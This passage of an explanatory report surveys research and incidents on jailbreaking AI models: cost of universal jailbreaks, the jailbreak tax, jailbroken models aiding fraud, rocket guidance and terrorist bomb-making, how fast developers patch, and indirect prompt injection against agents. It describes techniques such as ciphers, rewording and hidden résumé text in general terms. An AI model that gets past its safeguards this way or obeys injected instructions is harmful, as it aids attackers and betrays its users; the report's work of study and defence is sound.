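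Universal jailbreaks may exist even where the last column shows zero. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants found under its incentives, and a more skilled or better-equipped group may find more.

### How far models differ

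Each of these trials tested one company's safeguards or a set of research defences. Timm and colleagues, of the nonprofit FAR.AI, attacked models from four companies in the same way in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and used software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, drawing on a set of 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran only the promising ones on all 360. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

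The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those dollar figures are averages over many jailbreaks, some of them near-copies of one another, and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one universal jailbreak in a given domain, correcting for near-copies. In every domain except biology, the estimates were between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini.

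In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested, a claim the technical report does not support.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues could give only a lower limit of about $14,200 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. This limit rests on the rule of thumb that if $n$ random trials all fail, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, up to 0.3% of the combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, and finding one at that rate would cost roughly $14,200. The true cost by this method could be much higher or even unlimited.

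A different method could also be cheaper. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because these cost more to run at scale, but a person at a chat window does adapt to replies. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok and Gemini were poorly defended against known techniques, but much weaker evidence about whether a skilled person could have broken the other two models.

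Franco's tests of Anthropic's models included adaptive attacks and covered a newer model, Fable 5.1. An attacker model worked through 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using two methods. One reworded the request persuasively in a single try, and the other tried many variations, using the target's replies to guide them. Across both methods, confirmed success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

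Fable 5.1, the newest model, was the easiest to break, mainly because persuasion worked on it 7.63% of the time, against 0.42% for Fable 5. Persuasion worked on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. But Franco used a newer attacker model for the Fable 5.1 tests, which may account for part of the difference. Fable 5 also did better partly because it replied less often. The adaptive search succeeded on 10.1% of the prompts that Opus 4.8 answered, compared with 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

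Fable 5 had no universal jailbreak in one study and hundreds of confirmed jailbreaks in the other, but the two results are compatible. Timm and colleagues looked for a single combination that would work on most requests about weapons or hacking, where developers have concentrated their defences. Franco counted individual successes over a much wider range of harms, including misinformation and bad financial advice. A model can be very hard to break with a universal jailbreak in the most dangerous domains and still regularly give a small number of harmful answers elsewhere.

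### People compared with automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues' contest allows the closest comparison of human and automated attacks. It tested indirect prompt injection, so the results may not carry over to chat jailbreaks. The participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

On the 29 scenarios where the participants together reached a 100% success rate, the automated search reached 69% and needed more queries. But this compares one run of the search with up to 500 people, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved the search's result considerably.

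Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than it. The comparison is rough because, as Nasr and colleagues note, people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. On these numbers, a large crowd does better than one automated search, but a typical individual may not.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that human judgment can improve an automated process. Besides the 1,000 random combinations, Timm and colleagues tested 500 that an experienced red-teamer had picked from the same techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's combinations (77%) were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of the expert's combinations (46%) were universal, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. The expert left out techniques that rarely help and used the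 effective ones repeatedly.

This knowledge made the search far more efficient but did not reveal new kinds of weakness. The expert's combinations and the random ones did best in almost exactly the same domains, with a correlation of 0.93. The expert also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the expert could only combine techniques already on the list, so the test could not show whether a person would have invented something that the software lacked.

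Cost complicates any ranking of human and automated attacks. Li and colleagues put human testing at orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks, and a program can work through thousands more requests than a person would have the patience for. Franco's automated attacker needed no expert, and when it succeeded, it usually did so within its first one or two revisions. Automated attacks are already the better tool for finding many ordinary failures. For the best-defended systems, the most informative case may be the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, because they used automated tools as well as their own skill.

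### What testers are told to look for

Results also depend on the instructions that testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others defined one narrow risk at length. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

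To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had given to human testers. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker then followed each version to write 100 prompts for each of five open models, 22,500 in all.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions were either very general or very specific about the harm than when they were in between. Short and long instructions also succeeded more often than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

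The attackers were language models, which are known to be sensitive to wording, so people may respond differently. But scoring rules seem to have had a similar effect in the human trials. Anthropic's testers learned to satisfy the grading rubric, and the prize for short prompts shaped what people submitted to Nasr and colleagues' contest. Feffer and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their instructions with their results, since a low success rate may mean only that testers weren't asked to look where the model was vulnerable.

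## What does a successful jailbreak give its author?

A screenshot of a jailbroken reply shows that the model did not refuse, but not whether the answer is correct or, if it is, whether it would let anyone do something they could not do before. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model into explaining how to open a particular safe. The explanation helps a thief only if it is right and would have been hard to get another way. The model may describe a mechanism that the safe does not have, or it may describe the real one accurately but add nothing to the manufacturer's repair manual.

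Most success rates count cooperative replies, so they can be much higher than the share of replies that would actually help an attacker.

### Empty jailbreaks and the jailbreak tax

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) describes jailbreaks that get a model to cooperate but yield little of use. Its scoring method, StrongREJECT, rates how specific and convincing a reply is, as well as whether the model refused. Souly and colleagues found that many published attacks got the model to comply, but with replies that were worse than its answers to ordinary, harmless prompts.

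Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They used maths and biology questions with known answers, so they could mark the replies right or wrong. The tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses under a jailbreak:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{base} - A_{jail}}{A_{base}},$$

where $A_{base}$ is the model's accuracy with no safeguards in the way and $A_{jail}$ is its accuracy when jailbroken. A model that falls from 80% to 40% has paid a tax of 50%. Across eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tax ranged from almost nothing to over 90%. It was highest for attacks such as PAIR, in which another model rewords the request. A likely reason is that rewording can change the question, as it did for some of the testers in Anthropic's first bounty.

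If every effective jailbreak required a prompt so convoluted that it spoiled the model's answer, developers would have a second line of defence against attackers who got past the safeguards.

### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers can count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Nineteen disguised the text with a cipher. The researchers tried each jailbreak on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. They also asked each question in ten ways and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

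When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 percentage points, when it could think for as long as it needed. Even jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference between the models came from their ability to read the disguised question. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded the text were much more likely to answer correctly. Multiple-choice tests probably understate how much performance the weaker models lost, because a model that doesn't understand a four-option question can still guess right a quarter of the time.

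The tax was also higher on tasks that require more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on a benchmark that mainly tests recall and 21.8% on graduate-level science questions, which require the most reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks. In a preliminary test, they also gave a multi-step task to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, and some of the jailbreaks cut its performance by an average of 40%. A jailbroken strong model may therefore recall facts almost as well as before but do much worse on a long project.

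Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the 7.7% average is a poor guide to how much accuracy a jailbreaker would lose against a real product. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology requests. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search, combined reliable evasion with a low tax. It evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The next best method, which came from professional testers, reached 84% evasion on two of the three protected models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some elaborate ciphers also got through often but reduced accuracy by about a third. The tax has nearly disappeared for attackers with good search software, but people who write prompts by hand still seem to incur it when they face a strong classifier.

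These results do not overturn the earlier ones either. All 28 jailbreaks use fixed templates, so the study leaves out attacks in which a model rewords the request, the kind that caused the largest losses in accuracy in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues. It also covers only one company's models and assumes that accuracy on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. That advice holds even if the average loss is uncertain, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works well.

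### Would the instructions work?

Benchmarks measure average accuracy, so a jailbreaker cannot use them to check whether a particular set of instructions is right. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built an automated checker called SEAV to do this. It splits a reply into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, and works out which steps must come before others. A language model then judges whether someone could follow the procedure and achieve the harmful aim.

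The researchers ran SEAV on samples from four public collections of replies that other people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51.0% of the sampled replies from one collection, 34.7% from another and 22.1% from a third, but accepted all 77 from the fourth, whose labels the researchers consider more reliable. Overall, it rejected about 24% of the 245 replies, mostly for false claims or procedures that would not work. These figures show how often SEAV's verdicts differed from the original labels, but nobody independently determined which were right.

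Wu and colleagues also tested five existing judging methods on 154 answers that models had written to look harmful while containing deliberate errors. The methods accepted between 57% and 96% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT accepted the most, probably because it gives convincing answers higher scores, and these were written to convince. SEAV did better but still accepted 42.2%. The researchers did not confirm that every answer was wrong, so the methods may have been right to accept some of them.

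In another test, they took ordinary how-to guides and put the steps in an order that could not work. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had accepted, compared with 61.0% for SEAV. But SEAV does not reliably catch vagueness. In a spot check, it passed instructions such as "drill a hole" that left out the details a person would need.

### Why jailbreakers often cannot check

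A person working alone usually has even less evidence of whether the model's output works. Software is the easiest to check, because exploit code either runs or fails, and a researcher can try it safely on their own machine. Testing instructions for a chemical or biological weapon would take specialist skills, controlled materials and a laboratory, and would probably be a crime. A web search can confirm individual facts, but it is a poor way to tell whether the whole procedure would work.

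A jailbreak can look better than it is, because fluent, technical prose easily impresses someone who does not know the subject. The results for automated judges suggest that careful reading without expertise is not enough to assess the output.

A jailbreak's result can be more serious than it appears. A non-expert may overlook a short, correct answer because it looks unimpressive. A responsible researcher may stop as soon as the model begins to comply, without learning how much more it would have revealed. Researchers who publish usually black out the dangerous parts, which is sensible but prevents readers from judging them. Checkers that assess one reply at a time, as SEAV does, would also miss partial answers that become useful when combined.

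*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a report that Rich Barton-Cooper sent to SpaceXAI in October 2025. It included redacted screenshots of what he calls clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Screenshots like these are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but a chemist would have to judge whether the guidance was sound. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive such reports and have outside specialists validate the model's answers.

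### What the answer adds

Even a correct answer may give an attacker nothing new. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, defines uplift as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. "Confident nonsense" therefore provides no uplift. A model can provide uplift by saving time or making success more reliable.

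The article reports a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The testers sent each request once and used no jailbreak. About a third of the replies gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. This is a useful baseline, because a jailbreak adds only what the model would otherwise have withheld. But the average is weak evidence about the best-defended commercial products, because 23 of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and two of those had been stripped of their safety training.

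Tech Against Terrorism tested whether models give information that isn't already public by comparing their answers with the results of equivalent web searches run by software. On CBRN weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. This is good evidence against the strongest form of a common objection, that all of this information is on the internet anyway. It does not show how often such answers occur, since a single one was enough for a model to count.

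A jailbreak of a frontier model also adds little if an attacker can get equally good help from an open-weight model that never refuses. Anthropic considered what other AI models could do when it rated the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

### What developers have seen

Developers can read conversations that outsiders cannot, which makes their threat reports valuable. However, they choose which cases to report and have an interest in how their safeguards appear. The reports also omit misuse that neither the safeguards nor the investigators detected.

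Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It follows three reports from 2025, the last of which described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic says many kinds of attackers have since adopted this method. The company presents the new cases as notable rather than typical, and only one, about illicitly copying a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models.

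In one case, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, then built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would previously have required a team. But the activist worked entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. These hide who is using the model but don't make it more likely to comply. Much of the work was also writing and debugging code, which can look like legitimate programming. Although the case is strong evidence that AI helped an attacker, it therefore provides little evidence about what jailbreaking contributed.

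Evading safeguards mattered more to a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it got others through by hiding their purpose. The group then test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It judges that the people behind such projects already had the hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of software engineers.

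The biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest, exchanging thousands of messages over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. Another user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the research had an explicit benign aim, so the user did not need a jailbreak. In a third case, a platform serving virologists automatically sent requests to another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them, so its users did not need to jailbreak Claude.

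A refusal can still change what an operation produces. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

Google also reports a lot of ordinary assistance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, state-backed groups used AI in late 2025 to write code, research known software flaws and gather information about targets. An Iranian group used it to search for official email addresses. A model would normally do these tasks for anyone who asked, so this kind of misuse is not by itself evidence of a jailbreak.

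Attackers' own records avoid some of the problems with developers' accounts. Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed commercial models and easily got past the safeguards. These logs are direct evidence, but hackers careless enough to expose them may not represent the more skilled ones.

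### A fraudster and his assistant

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals. They probably mean a case that Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* documents in unusual detail. In May 2026 the security company found the exposed files of a Russian-speaking man who ran a Telegram channel while posing as an American patriot. He had jailbroken Google's Gemini and used it for propaganda, hacking and cryptocurrency fraud.

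A Russian cybercriminal used a jailbroken Gemini CLI to write his posts, set up servers, fix his code and guess variations on his victims' passwords. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. A scheme to inflate the price of a digital token and sell it collapsed before it made meaningful money. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) adds that he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and gained access to its database.

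The evidence that he did these things is strong, because the researchers had his prompts, Gemini's replies and some record of the results. The jailbreak most clearly helped with the password guessing and the fraud planning, where Gemini assisted him even though he stated his intentions openly. He probably didn't need a jailbreak for server administration and debugging. Trend Micro also lists the channel's 17,000 subscribers among the results of the jailbreak, but he had been running the channel since 2021 and automated it only from September 2025. The company concludes that AI increased the scale of his work without making it very profitable.

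### Boko Haram's AI units

The most alarming case in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article is Boko Haram, which is reportedly training members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosives and attack planning. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the original source is a report by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, published on 10 July 2026. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria.

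HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes interviews with former members, who said that foreign jihadists had visited their camps to teach selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. Both main factions set up specialist units that put questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems, then passed the answers to commanders. Interviewees described refusals as manageable, and one said that AI's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful.

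This evidence comes from memory, with no chat logs to check it against, and a former fighter may not know whether the AI or something else caused a bigger explosion. The similar accounts from two rival factions make it more credible that the training took place, but do much less to establish how useful it was. Juelich does not measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

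The accounts may also be out of date. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although HSToday dates some training sessions as late as 2025. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons and that jailbroken models may already be able to help with such weapons. The interviews support the claim about willingness, but HSToday reports that the group's actual use of AI remains conventional.

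Some of the group's questions were general enough that a model might have answered them without a jailbreak. Jailbreaking probably mattered most for bomb design and attack planning, which safeguards specifically aim to block. But Boko Haram was already making bombs and had foreign trainers who could supply other expertise. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's interviewees mainly described stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. These gains fit that prediction, though they could still lead to many deaths.

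## How long does a jailbreak keep working?

The methods that former Boko Haram members described may have stopped working since 2024, or they may need only a little rewording. How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore depends on whether a reworded version counts as the same jailbreak.

An exact prompt usually stops working first, because a developer can block it by recognising the text. A researcher can use the technique behind it, such as a particular kind of role-play, to write many more prompts after that one fails. The weakness the technique exploits tends to last longest. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, for example, come from the way developers train models, so blocking one technique leaves both in place.

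Simple disguises such as encodings sometimes worked on GPT-4 but did poorly against later models. But Townsend (2026) reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that researchers had got past both models' safeguards by encrypting the harmful instructions. The new prompts exploited a similar weakness, since the safeguards again could not recognise the disguised request as harmful.

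### What a developer can change, and how fast

A developer can respond to a jailbreak most quickly by banning the tester's account or applying stricter settings to it. This takes effect immediately, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else. If a researcher's prompt suddenly fails, the developer may have restricted that researcher's account rather than fixed the jailbreak.

A developer can also edit the system prompt without retraining the model, but the effect is harder to predict. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that giving a model a different personality through the system prompt changed how well it resisted jailbreaks. So a jailbreak may work in one application and fail in another that uses the same model.

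Classifiers take longer to change, but a developer can retrain one without changing the model it protects. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested weekly classifier updates in *JailbreaksOverTime*. By contrast, they write, the model's own safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive.

Further safety training does not always require much data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used between 830 and 1,330 examples to train models to resist jailbreaks. But a developer also has to check that the new version does everything else as well as the old one.

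### How long prompts lasted in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best record of jailbreak prompts in circulation, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers 1,405 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and groups those with similar wording into 131 families. Most families were small, and their prompts circulated for an average of only 42 days. The larger families lasted 208 days on average, probably because users passed on prompts that worked and wrote variants of them.

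Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. Users in one Discord group tried to keep their prompts working by asking others not to post them publicly. That family of prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

To see how long the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues replayed them on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows the results for prompts from the 11 largest families.

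| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions asked directly | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The direct questions often succeeded because they included subjects such as legal and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 was fairly willing to discuss throughout the year. But by November, a question was much less likely to get an answer with an old jailbreak prompt than without one. The November version even refused to add one and one when asked inside a prompt that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts.

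OpenAI's update stopped most of the exact prompts but only weakened the techniques behind them, and light rewording could get past it. Changing a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average prompt recovered only partly, to between 27% and 39% depending on the method of rewording. It usually took fewer than ten attempts to find a version that worked better than the original.

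### Blocking a technique from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole attack method after seeing it succeed once. They took one successful example of each of six methods and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, covering a range of harmful requests. They then trained an input classifier on the imitations and on ordinary, harmless queries.

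Averaged over three models, this reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same methods by 99.6%. For variants the classifier had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%. When the classifier learned from only the original examples, it let through about 12% of attacks, compared with 1.3% when it also had the full set of imitations. Peng and colleagues also tried filters for particular text patterns. These worked well against the original methods but noticeably worse against the variants, as one would expect of a defence that recognises wording.

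The repair faced an easier test than it would in real life, because the researchers prepared the attacks in advance and no attacker studied the repaired system to find a way round it. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the repair worked might be able to design an attack against it.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak, through monitoring or a report. A repair on the second day prevents most of the help an attacker would need over several weeks, but it comes too late if a single answer is enough.

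A classifier needs regular updates even when no one reports a new technique. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of hand-written jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on later ones. It missed 0.2% of them at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining, using the classifier's own outputs as labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless prompts. This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. The researchers warn that weekly retraining fails against completely new kinds of attack, and they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the classifier.

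### What happens when researchers replay old attacks

Old attacks generally do worse on newer models. *JailMeter* re-ran 11 published methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that success rates tended to fall with each generation. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that an attack developed against earlier models was much weaker on GPT-5.6 Sol, after disclosure and model updates, but still worked some of the time. The older attacks in that comparison either failed or triggered OpenAI's filters. The trend has exceptions, such as Fable 5.1, which was easier to break than Fable 5 in Franco's automated tests.

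A prompt can also stop working even if no one has fixed the vulnerability it exploits. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models by repeating the initial training and the safety training with different random settings, then compared 91 jailbreak templates on each model. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the random order of their safety training, but in only 27% of pairs whose initial training was done in separate runs on the same data.

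The prompts that most often broke one model carried over much better as a group, breaking a model from another training run about 93% as often. The models had at most a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to frontier models. But they suggest that a single favourite prompt is a poor test of whether a developer has fixed anything.

A single attempt is poor evidence of whether a jailbreak still works, because replies to the same prompt can vary widely. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared ten replies to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from complete failure to full success. The original result may also be unreliable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not reproduce some published success rates, so a low score on a new model does not always mean that the attack has become less effective.

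Even a careful replay overstates robustness because it leaves out the attacker. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that a stored prompt stays the same after a refusal, while an attacker can revise each attempt and learn where a defence holds and where it fails. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should call a defence robust if it has faced only a fixed set of attacks.

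Developers can also train on public test sets. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, warns that their models may then be only "seemingly safe". *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes an earlier case of relying on flawed test data in computer security, where researchers tested intrusion detectors for over a decade on data from the early 1990s that was obsolete within two years.

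### Why repairs do not spread, and what they cost

A technique often works on several companies' models, so it can keep working on others after one company fixes its own. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected were mostly for ChatGPT, yet the best of them succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. Protection still varied between companies in 2026, when FAR.AI's mostly public techniques produced universal jailbreaks only for Grok and Gemini.

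Companies differ in the classifiers they use and in how many false refusals they will accept. They may also be unaware of each other's problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that confidentiality agreements can leave a tester unsure whether they may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that affects both.

Repairs can cause false refusals because a classifier or model has to generalise from one attack to similar ones, and some harmless requests also resemble the attack. GPT-3.5's refusal to do simple addition is an extreme case, and Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 also blocked some routine coding. Peng and colleagues found only a small increase in refusals, but they measured it on ordinary ChatGPT queries from which others had already filtered inappropriate content, so few would have resembled a jailbreak. They had also trained the classifier on queries from the same collection, which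 they think partly explains the small increase.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* uses a harder test, made up of harmless requests that look harmful. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed failures of particular models so that researchers can fix each failure and check what else the fix breaks.

### The dispute over how fast repairs can be made

Google describes fixing jailbreaks as slow. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report harmful content through the feedback tools in Google's products, which record details such as the model version. Google's safety teams use these details for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar statement from Google and reject it, arguing that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it and that some methods block a whole class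 of jailbreaks from a few examples.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, how long the underlying weakness lasts and how long a single technique works. Google's position is strongest on the underlying weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls inputs designed to make a model fail a "foundational and unsolved problem" in machine learning. Peng and colleagues agree, and they proposed rapid response because a decade of research on similar attacks against image classifiers had made little progress. But none of this shows that a developer needs months to block a newly reported technique, and Google's announcement gives no repair times.

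Barton-Cooper and Gleave have better evidence about techniques. Peng and colleagues' experiment supports them directly, and Anthropic blocked the reported method for Fable 5 with a new classifier. FAR.AI's results suggest that other companies have found defences against public techniques that still work on Gemini, although they don't show how long this took. The evidence for "usually" is weak because the experiment covered six methods on models from 2024 or earlier, and Fable 5 is a single case.

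A developer with a good classifier can probably block most reported techniques long before it finishes retraining the model. Retraining may still be necessary, but that is no reason to leave a known technique open in the meantime. How much the classifier helps depends on how soon an attacker can get around it, and neither developers nor attackers have figures for that.

### How to measure durability properly

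A useful measure would include the attacker's effort. Let $S_b(t)$ be the share of reported techniques that a skilled person can get working again with $b$ hours of effort, $t$ days after the developer learned of them. A replay test measures only $S_0(t)$, the share that still works without changes. If a developer blocked the exact prompts within a week, $S_0(7)$ could fall close to zero while $S_{10}(7)$ stayed high, because ten hours of rewording would restore most of the techniques.

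Testers would need to try each prompt several times, from an ordinary account, and record the model version and system prompt. They would also have to measure how often the model refuses similar but harmless requests before and after each fix. Otherwise a developer could score well by making the model refuse almost everything.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could run such a test. Red-teamers attack the system while the developer repairs it every 24 hours. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak might use it on every test request before the next repair, whereas a real attacker would spend much of the day on other work. The developer therefore also repairs the system once the red-teamer has sent as many requests as a real attacker could use in a day. If jailbreaks are too rare to test the repairs, the developer makes variations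 of one that worked and gives them to different red-teamers.

The independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also publish how long jailbreaks take to fix in each model. Without such figures, outsiders must rely on individual claims. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who in July described several ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots says that a jailbreak still works and that the company does not answer emails about it. If the claim is true, Anthropic may never have fixed the weakness, or it may have blocked one version of the jailbreak and missed the next.

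## What changes when the model reads outside text and can act?

The person typing is the attacker in a chat jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection. To carry out an injection, the attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, only a way to put text where the model will read it, such as an email to someone whose assistant summarises their inbox, or a comment on a software project.

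The harm is also different, because a jailbroken chatbot produces text that someone still has to use, while an agent (a model that can take actions through other software) may have forwarded messages or deleted files before anyone notices. Refusal training offers little protection, because a user might legitimately ask the model to forward an email.

People who are not criminals also plant such text. Job applicants have used white text on a white background to hide instructions in their résumés and get better ratings from AI screening tools. Some academics have hidden similar instructions in their papers to win favourable reviews.

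### Private data, outside text and a way out

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent can read private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An email assistant meets the first two conditions as soon as it opens the inbox, because anyone can send its owner a message. It meets the third if it can send email or, less obviously, if it can load an image from an outsider's server, because the image's web address can carry data.

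Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, warns more broadly that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. An attacker can also do damage without stealing data, for example by getting an agent to delete files or make a payment.

A model that reads outside text may mislead its user even if it cannot act. In December 2024 The Guardian showed that invisible text on a web page could make ChatGPT's search tool give a positive assessment of a product despite negative reviews on the same page.

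### Flaws that researchers found in real products

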